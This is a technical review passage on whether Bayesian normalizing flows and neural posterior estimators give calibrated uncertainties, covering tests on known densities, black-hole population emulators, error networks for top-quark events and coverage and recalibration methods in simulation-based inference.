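The methods differ most in computation when one wants many draws. A band from 500 refitted flows requires 500 trainings. The martingale posterior for flows needs only one training and 500 short simulations that can run in parallel, but the analyst has to set a width. Wifi ensembles need no draws, since the formula gives the interval directly, but fitting their weights takes data away from training the networks, and poor networks make the first assumption fail. Benevedes and Thaler tried using the same data for both and saw no loss of coverage in the cases they checked, though their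 guarantee no longer applies.

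## Do the stated uncertainties hold up when the true density is known?

All the methods described so far can put error bars on a density. The most direct way to test those error bars is to fit data drawn from a known density. Three studies did this for Bayesian normalizing flows, but only one measured coverage over independent datasets.

### A ring with a sharp edge

The ring-shaped density that Bieringer and colleagues designed is difficult for a flow to fit. It is zero inside a radius of 4, rises steeply from that edge, and falls off in a long tail. The flow has to produce the hole and the edge by transforming a single Gaussian.

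They fitted the two Bayesian flows described earlier to each of their five training sets. The variational flow has an adjustable penalty factor $k$, and the sampled flow has an adjustable noise level. They tried four values of each setting, compared the coverage curves with the diagonal, and continued with $k = 10$ and a noise level of 0.1, choices that required the true density.

Averaged over the whole plane, the variational flow looked very well calibrated. But when calibration was measured separately at each radius, using 200 by 200 bins of equal probability, this flow's intervals contained the true value too rarely between radii 4 and 5 and slightly too often farther out. The sampled flow was well calibrated near the edge and slightly underconfident beyond it.

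The variational flow failed because the penalty made its density too smooth, with too little probability below a radius of 4.5 and too much between 4.5 and 5. The two flows had very similar uncertainties, so the variational flow's band had a reasonable width but was in the wrong place. With $k = 5$, the oversmoothing was limited to radii below 4.3, but the flow then overestimated the tail.

The sampled flow's better result is also uncertain. Its coverage curve is smooth because it averages over the 200 bins around the ring, but neighbouring bins in one fit tend to be wrong together. If all the bins at some radius were right or wrong together, an estimate of 80% coverage from five fits would have a standard error of 18 percentage points.

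The number of posterior draws also matters. Bieringer and colleagues chose the noise level using ten sets of weights per chain. Even if a posterior is exactly right, the true value falls outside the range of ten draws 2 times in 11, so an interval meant to hold the whole posterior would contain the truth only 82% of the time. Choosing the noise level with ten draws therefore favours a posterior that is a little too wide. This may be one reason the sampled flow looked slightly underconfident when they later used 50 draws.

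The most serious limitation is that the flows were tuned and tested on the same density. In Franssen and Szabó's regression experiments, a widening factor that looked adequate on one curve failed on another, and the ring experiment doesn't rule out the same problem for a noise level of 0.1.

### How much a generated sample is worth

Bieringer and colleagues used the error bars to estimate how many real events a large generated sample is worth. Physicists want to replace slow simulations with fast generated ones, but a flow trained on 10,000 events cannot supply unlimited information. For a bin in which the posterior draws have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they define the equivalent number of independent points as

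$$\hat t = \frac{\bar g^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the flow gives a bin's probability to within 10%, that estimate is as precise as a count of 100 points, which also has a relative error of 10%. By this measure, the sampled flow's estimates for fine bins were each equivalent to about 120 points. With 100 such bins, the generated sample would be equivalent to about 12,000 points, slightly more than the training set.

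To check the estimate, they compared the flow's average density with an independent sample of the estimated size. For the sampled flow, the two were about equally accurate with more than 1,000 bins. The variational flow was less accurate than its error bars implied, so a physicist who relied on them would have overestimated the value of the generated data.

*Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) also estimates the value of generated data from a Bayesian network's uncertainty. It assumes this uncertainty describes the difference between the learned density and the true one. On the ring, that assumption was reasonable for the sampled flow with fine bins but not for the variational flow.

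### Why error bars fail at sharp features

Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, explain that flows round off steps in the density because they apply smooth transformations to a simple base distribution. Every set of weights in the posterior has this limitation, so the differences between draws do not reveal it.

If the true density jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous fitted density that is close to 0 on one side of the jump and close to 1 on the other must equal 0.5 somewhere in between. The true density there is either 0 or 1, so a band extending 0.1 above and below the fit misses it. More data can narrow the region where this happens but cannot remove it, so a simultaneous band of that width fails on every dataset.

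Bellagente and colleagues' flow made the narrow Z boson peak too wide, which is a milder case of the same problem. In their tests on simple shapes, they left out the boundaries, where the network was unstable and its uncertainties grew very large. For the ramp density $2x$ on the unit square, they kept only coordinates between 0.1 and 0.9. The excluded strip holds 36% of the probability, so the good agreement they report does not apply to the regions where a flow has the most trouble.

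### Black-hole populations

Ray (2025), in *Emulating compact binary population synthesis simulations with uncertainty quantification and model comparison*, tested Bayesian flows on simulated pairs of black holes. The simulator follows pairs of massive stars until they become black holes that merge. Its output depends on two poorly known quantities: how efficiently the stars expel a shared envelope of gas, and how fast the black holes spin when they form. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so Ray trained a flow to predict the distribution of black-hole properties for any values of these quantities.

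The simulations covered 20 combinations of these values. Ray kept one combination as the test and used 20 pairs from each of the others, or 380 pairs in total. This test is demanding because the flow has to predict a population it has never seen. The flow's published model-comparison score implies that it had about 761,000 weights, or 2,000 per data point.

Ray used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with four chains of 1,500 draws each. To make this feasible, the prior allowed each weight to move only a fraction $\sigma_0$ from its fitted value. With $\sigma_0 = 0.25$, a weight fitted at 0.8 can range from 0.6 to 1.0, and a weight fitted at 0.01 can change by only 0.0025. The chains therefore explore the region around one solution, and the data are used twice, to centre the prior and to compute the likelihood.

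In the earlier example of 100 Gaussian draws, a prior on the mean that is centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.071 instead of the correct 0.1. The posterior's 95% interval contains the true mean in only 83% of datasets. A much wider prior would cause almost no harm. Ray argues that the prior is acceptable because the posterior's predictions are much narrower than the prior's, and recommends increasing $\sigma_0$ if the posterior reaches the prior's limits.

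The coverage curves behaved as this example suggests. The flow was overconfident when $\sigma_0$ was very small. As $\sigma_0$ grew, the curves approached the diagonal, and at the largest values the flow was slightly underconfident. Ray chose $\sigma_0 = 0.25$ because its curve matched the diagonal well, which again required knowing the true population.

Ray divided the draws from a single posterior into random subsets, built an interval from each, and counted how many contained the true population. Ray concludes that the intervals contain the truth as often as they should, on average over all regions. But the subsets all come from the same 380 pairs, so their intervals are nearly the same, and the resulting curves do not measure coverage over repeated datasets.

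In the Gaussian example, suppose the sample mean happens to be 0.25 too high. The correct 95% interval then misses the truth, and so does the interval from every large subset of the posterior draws, giving a coverage of 0%. If the sample mean is only 0.05 too high, every subset's interval contains the truth and the coverage is 100%, even if the stated uncertainty is half what it should be. Averaging over many bins gives values in between, but they measure how much of the true density lies within the band fitted to one dataset.

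A curve below the diagonal is also ambiguous. Ray points out that $\sigma_0$ may be too small, or so large that the chains got stuck around a poor solution.

### The comparison with ensembles

Ray also trained 150 flows by maximum likelihood, each on a different random selection of 380 pairs. The coverage of their intervals was too high or too low, and Ray judged the Bayesian flow better calibrated. However, the 150 flows together could draw on up to 57,000 pairs, while the Bayesian flow had only 380. A user with only 380 pairs would have to resample them, and the comparison did not include such a bootstrap.

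Combining flows trained on independent datasets also changes what good coverage would look like. *Unbinned extraction of γ from B→DK with normalizing flows* (2026) describes 25 flows trained on independent simulated datasets of particle decays, whose true density is known. The true density was within one standard deviation of the ensemble's average at 94.8% of points, where the standard deviation measures how much the individual flows differ.

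The truth lies within one standard deviation of the flows' average at 94.8% of points, compared with the usual 68%. If the flows' errors were purely random, though, the average of 25 would be five times as accurate as one flow, and the truth would be within that distance almost everywhere. The other 5.2% of points therefore suggest a systematic error at least about as large as one flow's random error.

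### Statistical and systematic errors

Butter and colleagues estimate two kinds of error with separate models. Statistical error shrinks with more data of the same kind, and systematic error does not. A Bayesian flow estimates the statistical error. For the systematic error, they train another flow together with a small error network, which outputs an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ at every point. The two minimise

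$$\frac{[p_\theta(x) - p_{\text{target}}(x)]^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \log \sigma(x),$$

where $p_{\text{target}}$ is the density the flow should reproduce. For a given error, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(x)$ equals the size of the error. If the flow typically misses by 0.03 in some region, the network learns to output 0.03 there.

They tested both models on the ramp density. First, they added random noise of 0.25% to 10% of the density to the target values. The error network's uncertainty followed the noise closely, but the Bayesian flow's did not. Then they removed the noise and varied the training set from 125 to 512,000 points. The Bayesian flow's median uncertainty fell 64-fold, as one over the square root of the sample size, while the error network's stayed constant.

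Butter and colleagues conclude that each model learns its own kind of error. But the result for the Bayesian flow partly follows from the setup. For the noise test, they trained it on noisy density values with the squared error as its log-likelihood, which amounts to assuming a fixed noise level. In a linear model, the posterior width then depends on the assumed noise, not the actual noise. A correct statistical uncertainty should grow at least a little with the actual noise. Averaging 100 noisy measurements reduces the noise to a tenth, so doubling the noise still doubles the error of the average.

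The error network's good calibration is also partly to be expected, because its training loss pushes the average squared pull towards 1. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error. With 10% noise, the pulls followed a standard Gaussian in every region examined. Without added noise, they formed two peaks, because the flow was consistently too high in some places and too low in others. The network had learned the size of a fixed error, which anyone with the target density could calculate directly.

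The systematic error included noise from the training process. When Butter and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the smallest learned uncertainty fell in proportion to the square root of the learning rate.

### Top quarks in 16 dimensions

The realistic test used simulated collisions that produce a pair of top quarks, which then decay. Sixteen numbers describe each event. The simulator can provide the exact density, but Butter and colleagues trained the error network without it. Their training target was a rough flow corrected with a classifier, as described earlier.

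With a rough flow trained briefly on all 16 variables, the pulls were close to Gaussian. With a flow that ignored correlations between the angles, the pulls had a sharp peak and long tails, and the calibration curves deviated clearly from the diagonal at extreme values of the top pair's mass. These curves use the classifier-corrected density in place of the exact one, so they cannot reveal an error in the classifier.

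For the Bayesian flow, Butter and colleagues varied the training set from 2,500 to 2.4 million events and compared networks with 1.3 million and 6.4 million weights. At around 100,000 events, both networks gave the same uncertainty and followed the expected scaling. With few events, the larger network gave a larger uncertainty. They attribute this to weights that the data hardly constrain, whose distributions spread out to the width of the prior. When the number of events reached the number of weights, both networks deviated slightly from the scaling, probably because of a systematic error in the Bayesian estimate.

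The prior therefore affects the width when data are scarce, but on the ramp, changing the prior's width from 0.01 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

### Correct scaling is not coverage

Butter and colleagues report pulls and calibration curves only for the error network. For the Bayesian flow, they report how the median uncertainty depends on the sample size, the noise and the prior, but they do not test whether its bands contain the true density at the stated rate.

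An uncertainty can scale correctly with the amount of data and still be far too small. In the Gaussian example, an uncertainty of 0.01 after 100 draws and 0.001 after 10,000 scales correctly, but both values are ten times too small. Mean-field inference can cause this kind of error. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, 100 times as much data would shrink both the exact and approximate standard deviations tenfold, so the approximation would stay just as overconfident about the difference between the weights.

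It is still worth testing how the stated uncertainty scales with the number of training points, because it can shrink more slowly than expected. Bellagente and colleagues trained a Bayesian flow on 10,000 and then 1 million points from the density $3x^2$. At $x = 0.5$, the stated uncertainty fell from between 0.11 and 0.15 to about 0.03, a factor of roughly four instead of the expected ten.

| Study | Independent training data | What it tested in the Bayesian flow | Settings chosen using the truth |
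|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | Five sets of 10,000 points | Coverage, including coverage by radius | Penalty factor, noise level |
| Ray | One set of 380 pairs | How much of one density lies within its band | Width of the prior |
| Butter and colleagues | Many sample sizes | How the median uncertainty scales | None reported |

The best evidence that a flow's posterior can be calibrated therefore comes from the ring test, which used five datasets in two dimensions and a very small network. A stronger test would choose the settings on one set of known densities, then measure regional coverage on others with those settings fixed, using many independent training sets.

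### What a user can check without the truth

A user who has only data can still repeat the scaling test by training on subsets of different sizes. They can also split the data in half and fit a Bayesian flow to each half. If the stated uncertainties $\sigma_1(x)$ and $\sigma_2(x)$ are right, the difference between the two densities, divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, should have a standard deviation of about 1 over repeated splits of fresh data. In the Gaussian example with 100 draws in each half, the two means typically differ by about 0.14, but a stated uncertainty of 0.01 for each mean implies a difference of only 0.014. This check would detect the overconfidence, but it would miss an error that both fits share, such as a rounded edge.

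Held-out data can reveal shared errors. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend training a classifier to tell held-out data from generated data. Its output estimates the ratio of the true density to the model's, and values far from 1 show where the model is wrong. If the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, either the model is good or the classifier is bad. One can partly check the classifier by reweighting the generated data by the estimated ratios and seeing whether simple histograms then match the real data.

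Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, built a test of whether a model's errors are larger than its stated uncertainty. They show that ordinary tests are unsuitable because they treat the fit as exact, so any fitted model eventually fails as the test set grows. If a correct model with $P$ parameters is fitted to $N$ points, its expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is about $P/(2N)$. For a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are estimated from 10,000 points, this is only 0.0001, yet in their experiment an ordinary test rejected the fitted Gaussian once the test set was larger than the training set.

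Their test allows the fitted density to vary within its stated uncertainty and measures only the remaining disagreement with the data. They applied it to mixtures of Gaussians, whose uncertainty is easier to calculate than a flow's. With 100,000 training points from a known two-dimensional density, the ordinary test rejected the fit almost every time at 100,000 test points. The new test stayed calibrated up to 200,000 points when they estimated the uncertainty by refitting the mixture to data simulated from it. It failed with fewer points when they used a formula based on the curvature of the likelihood instead.

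On particle jets described by four numbers, the refitting version stayed calibrated only up to about 20,000 test points. Ensembles of around 100 flows, combined with fitted weights as in Benevedes and Thaler's method, did substantially worse than the mixtures. A mixture with too few components also failed, because the stated uncertainty does not include the error that arises when the model cannot fit the data.

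This kind of test detects uncertainties that are too small better than ones that are too large, since a very wide band is compatible with almost any data. Badaracco and colleagues add that trusting a model for a dataset of a given size requires a held-out sample at least that large. Users who turn to generative models because simulations are slow are unlikely to have a sample of that size.

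## Can scientists rely on neural densities to infer parameters?

Many scientific theories take the form of a simulator, a program that turns parameter values into random synthetic data. An epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak from an infection rate and a recovery rate, but usually wants the reverse, the rates that could have produced an observed outbreak. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of the observed data for each pair of rates, and computing it would mean adding up every random course the outbreak could take. Simulation-based inference replaces that calculation with many runs of the simulator. Its most direct form, neural posterior estimation, has three steps:

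1. Draw parameters $\theta$ from the prior, run the simulator to get data $x$, and repeat thousands of times.
2. Train a flow $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, whose transformation depends on $x$, to maximise the average of $\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ over the simulated pairs.
3. Put the real observation $x_o$ into the flow and use $q_\phi(\theta \mid x_o)$ as the posterior.

With unlimited simulations, a flexible enough flow recovers the exact posterior. A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of $\theta$ and $x$ from shuffled ones and converts its output into a density ratio, which wifi ensembles also estimate.

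*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives the example of a feather that takes 4.68, 6.97 and 9.69 seconds to fall from 3, 5 and 7 metres. After 10,000 simulated experiments, four methods gave similar posteriors for the strength of gravity and the feather's drag. The fall times were consistent with both being low or both being high.

That ambiguity comes from the observation, so more simulations would not remove it. Uncertainty about the density here means doubt about whether the network has learned the right posterior, and a flow with fixed weights does not represent that doubt.

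### Coverage when the simulator supplies the truth

For real data, nobody knows the true parameters, but every simulated dataset comes with them. Researchers can therefore simulate new pairs and count how often the flow's regions contain the true parameters. The expected coverage at level $1-\alpha$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in \Theta_{q(\theta \mid x)}(1-\alpha)\}\big],$$

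where $\Theta_{q(\theta \mid x)}(1-\alpha)$ is the smallest region that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the flow's probability. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard Gaussian prior and the simulator adds standard Gaussian noise to it. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation 0.71. A flow that has the right mean but half the right standard deviation would have 95% regions with an expected coverage of only 67%.

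Simulation-based calibration uses the same pairs to check a whole distribution at once. For each simulated $x$, scientists draw, say, 100 values from the flow's posterior and count how many are below the true $\theta$. Given $x$, the true $\theta$ is a draw from the exact posterior, so if the flow is right, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. With the overconfident flow in the example, the true $\theta$ would fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the flow's posterior 41% of the time, instead of 10%.

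Delaunoy ran this check on the feather with 1,000 simulated experiments, and the check rejected three of the four methods at the 1% level. The flow failed most clearly, with a p-value of 0.000033, while ratio estimation passed with 0.22. But the flow gave the true parameters a higher average log density than ratio estimation did (1.55 against 0.90), so its posterior was closer to the exact one on average. The test detects a systematic error but does not measure how large or important it is.

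### Why the prior passes, and why one observation can fail

A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage. In the Gaussian example, its 95% interval is always from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of the true values fall inside it because they come from that prior. Researchers therefore have to report coverage together with a measure of information, such as the average log density.

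Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, points out that earlier versions of the rank test could never detect this failure. Ranking the likelihood of the data instead of the parameter fixes this. In the example, the true $\theta$ gives the data a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does about 70% of the time, but it would do so only half the time if the draw came from the exact posterior. This version needs a computable likelihood, which many simulators do not provide.

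The prior also shows that expected coverage, because it is an average, can be perfect even when the intervals for individual observations are wrong. Its interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 99% of the exact posterior when $x = 0$ but only 74% when $x = 3$, so a scientist who observed 3 would get a badly wrong interval.

Expected coverage is also averaged over the prior, so it is weaker than honesty, as the earlier example with a narrow prior on a Gaussian mean showed.

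### The overconfidence benchmark

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured the expected coverage of seven algorithms on seven problems, including epidemics, predators and prey, colliding black holes and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. The failures were generally worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee good coverage. The paper plots coverage curves but does not tabulate the shortfalls, so it shows how widespread the problem is more precisely than how severe it is.

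Some of the algorithms, called amortized, train one network for all possible observations, while others work on a single observation. Sequential methods, which belong to the second group, use each round's estimated posterior to choose the parameters for the next round of simulations. This saves simulations, but if an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds leave them out, and Hermans and colleagues suggest that this could make the overconfidence grow from round to round. Overconfidence is also harder to check in methods that are not amortized. Testing an amortized network takes only new simulated pairs, at least 5,000 in this study, but to test the other methods the researchers had to repeat the whole procedure on 300 observations. They did not attempt this for the two astronomy problems because it required too much computation. A thousand simulations of the stellar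 streams take about 11 hours on one processor core.

Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network. Suppose two networks in the Gaussian example give $\theta$ means of 0.6 and 1.4 when the right answer is 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of their densities has a standard deviation of 0.64, closer to the correct 0.71, because the difference between their means widens the posterior. The ensembles could still be overconfident. Training each network on a bootstrap resample did not always help, perhaps because each one then saw fewer distinct simulations.

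Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because the wide ones only fail to exclude wrong parameter values, while the narrow ones exclude right values and can mislead later research. This is reasonable for testing theories, but unless posteriors must also be informative, the same argument would justify using the prior.

### A weight prior that starts from the parameter prior

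An ensemble of five networks is a crude substitute for a posterior over the weights. In *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024) wanted a weight posterior that stays reliable after very few simulations, when the prior on the weights largely determines the answer. The usual Gaussian prior on each weight does badly in this setting. On the test problem SLCP, in which the parameters control a Gaussian that generates four points in the plane, none of the prior widths they tried gave calibrated regions before training.

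Their solution turns the weakness of expected coverage into an advantage. Since the parameter prior $p(\theta)$ always has perfect expected coverage, they want the average network to return it before seeing any simulations. They treat the network as a function $f(\theta, x)$ that gives a posterior density, and place a Gaussian process on such functions with mean

$$\mu(\theta, x) = p(\theta).$$

The Gaussian process has mean $p(\theta)$, so the averaged posterior is exactly $p(\theta)$ for every $x$ and its expected coverage equals the stated level, whatever the covariance. The covariance must still let the functions depart from $p(\theta)$, because a model whose prior has no spread could never learn. For a parameter that is uniform between 0 and 10, the mean is 0.1 everywhere, and Delaunoy and colleagues set the standard deviation to half the mean, 0.05.

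A draw from this process is not a proper density. It is negative at about 2% of points and need not integrate to one. The logistic Gaussian process avoids this by exponentiating and normalising, but here the network does the work, because a flow produces only valid densities. The researchers transfer the prior to the weights by giving each weight its own Gaussian and tuning the means and standard deviations as follows:

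1. Pick random pairs of $\theta$ and $x$ across their possible ranges.
2. Draw networks from the current weight prior and compute their densities at those pairs.
3. Adjust the weight prior to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the networks' densities to the Gaussian process, and repeat with new pairs.

Tuning the prior takes no simulations if the ranges are known. On SLCP, the tuned prior was almost perfectly calibrated before training. But the match is only approximate, and the proof covers only the average before any data are seen. To train on simulations, the researchers use mean-field variational inference, which can be overconfident, and average 100 sampled networks.

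### Results with about ten simulations

They tested four problems and summarised each coverage curve by the area between it and the diagonal. An area of zero means calibrated on average, and a positive area means the regions are too wide. The overconfident flow in the Gaussian example would score −0.20. They reported positive areas for the Bayesian flow with around ten simulations. In one SLCP example, an ordinary flow excluded most of the plausible region at low simulation budgets, while the Bayesian flow gave a wide posterior.

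Delaunoy's thesis describes the results more cautiously. It reports areas that are positive or only slightly negative, and states that the method does not strictly guarantee cautious regions. The reported areas are medians of three runs, and opposite errors at different levels can cancel within an area.

The main drawback of the Bayesian network is that its estimates are less informative. The thesis estimates that it may need a few orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary flow to give the true parameters as high a density. Multiplying the penalty for moving away from the weight prior by 0.01 speeds up learning but sometimes brings overconfidence back. This is equivalent to counting every simulation 100 times, so the result is no longer the ordinary posterior over the weights. Each prediction also takes 100 network evaluations, which matters little when the simulator is slow.

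Delaunoy and colleagues needed the reduced penalty in their most realistic test, which inferred the density and clumpiness of matter in the universe. The full set of 44,100 simulations took over 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. They used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing, and report calibrated, informative posteriors with only a few hundred simulations. With 200 tests, however, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and simulating those tests took about 160,000 processor hours.

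Disagreement within an ensemble is also a poor measure of how much the networks don't know here. The Bayesian networks disagreed little at first, because nearly all of them gave slight variations of the parameter prior. Their disagreement rose as they began to learn, then fell as simulations accumulated. With very few simulations, their estimates are cautious because the parameter prior they share is wide.

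### Recalibrating the regions

If a network is overconfident, scientists can correct its regions afterwards. The simplest method is to measure expected coverage at every level and relabel the regions to match. In the Gaussian example, the flow's 99.99% region has 95% coverage, so they would report it as the 95% region. Conformal prediction makes this correction precise for a finite number of simulations. It scores each held-out pair by how badly the true $\theta$ fits the flow's posterior, and sets the region's boundary at the appropriate quantile of these scores.

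The coverage guarantee again holds only on average over observations. Suppose a flow's standard deviation is correct for half of the observations and too small by a factor of two for the rest. If the score is the distance from the mean, measured in the flow's standard deviations, a single cutoff of about 2.6 gives 90% coverage overall, but 99% for the first group and 81% for the second.

*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the boundary to the observation in two ways. One uses a regression tree to divide the possible observations into groups with similar scores and sets a boundary for each group, which guarantees coverage within each group. The other replaces each score with its percentile among the scores of draws from the flow's posterior for that observation. This still guarantees average coverage, but coverage at individual observations becomes correct only as the flow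 approaches the exact posterior.

They compared the methods on ten standard problems at the 90% level, with 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. They measured the average absolute gap between coverage and 90% across observations, so opposite errors could not cancel. With flows, both methods beat the existing ones on eight problems. On a predator–prey model, the single boundary did better. When the total budget was only 2,000 simulations, the tree did no better than a single boundary, probably because too few calibration points fell in each group. The experiments also used the same points to build the tree and set its boundaries, although the group guarantee requires separate sets.

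Recalibration corrects regions but not the density, and the regions depend on how one expresses the parameter. Delaunoy gives the example of a standard Gaussian $\theta$, whose smallest 95% region extends from −1.95 to 1.95. Transforming that range to $e^\theta$ gives 0.14 to 7.0, but the smallest 95% region for $e^\theta$ is 0.03 to 5.2. A flow can therefore appear conservative under one parameterization and overconfident under another.

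### Testing the posterior for one observation

Two kinds of test focus on the observation at hand. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) run the rank test with $\theta'$ drawn from the posterior for the real data instead of from the prior. They simulate new data from $\theta'$ and compute a second posterior from the real and new data together. If the inference is right, $\theta'$ is equally likely to have any rank among draws from the second posterior.

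One trial of the new test used a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, which can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The ordinary test found no problem with either version in 500 runs, because the troublesome parameter values were rare under the prior. The new test showed that each version was miscalibrated for one of two datasets. In a study of hare and lynx numbers, the ordinary test flagged a problem that was absent for the observed data. It took 6.5 hours for 250 runs, while the new test took 2.5 hours for 500.

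Both studies used Markov chains. The test takes seconds with an amortized network, but the network must accept datasets of different sizes. A network that always returns the prior would also pass if one ranked only the parameters, so Säilynoja and colleagues rank the likelihood as well. Localized versions, such as the one in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026), instead draw the test parameters from a distribution concentrated around the relevant region.

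*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish simulated pairs of $\theta$ and $x$ from pairs in which the flow supplied $\theta$. If the classifier does no better than chance at the real observation, the test gives no evidence against the flow. The method needs no draws from the exact posterior, but its reliability depends on the classifier. Delaunoy notes more broadly that most methods for checking or correcting the estimated posterior at an individual observation add another learned model, which has its own errors.

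### When the simulator is wrong

All these tests use simulated data, so a network can pass every one and still infer the wrong parameters from real data. Suppose an instrument adds 2 to every reading and the simulator omits this. If the true $\theta$ is 0, the exact posterior after 100 readings is centred near 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The faulty simulator is not misspecified by the usual definition, which *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) also uses, because $\theta = 2$ reproduces the readings perfectly. Delaunoy describes an alternative definition from Wehenkel and colleagues, under which a simulator is misspecified if it gives the wrong posterior. The faulty simulator is misspecified by that definition. The correction Wehenkel and colleagues propose uses some real measurements for which the parameters are known.

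Other errors produce data that the simulator could never generate. An exact Bayesian calculation then still settles on the closest available model, as in the earlier example of a Gaussian fitted to Laplace data. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this as a wrong but interpretable answer. Nothing ensures that a neural posterior will do the same, because its training does not constrain it for observations outside the simulated range. Delaunoy cites work in which small, deliberately chosen changes to an observation drastically altered the posterior.

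*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that, on a two-dimensional Gaussian problem, neural posteriors got worse as the simulator departed further from the truth, and an incorrect prior did more harm than an incorrect likelihood. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, give more weight to simulations that resemble the real data and use a posterior estimator designed to tolerate mismatch. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully solves the problem when the simulator's structure is wrong.

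The review gives the example of a coastal flood simulator tuned to past storms. Given data from a rare Category 5 storm, the network might confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge. A scientist can catch this with a posterior predictive check, which simulates storms from the inferred parameters and compares them with the real one. The same check would not reveal the faulty instrument, because the instrument's readings match the simulator's at $\theta = 2$. To detect that error, a scientist would need to measure something whose true value is already known.
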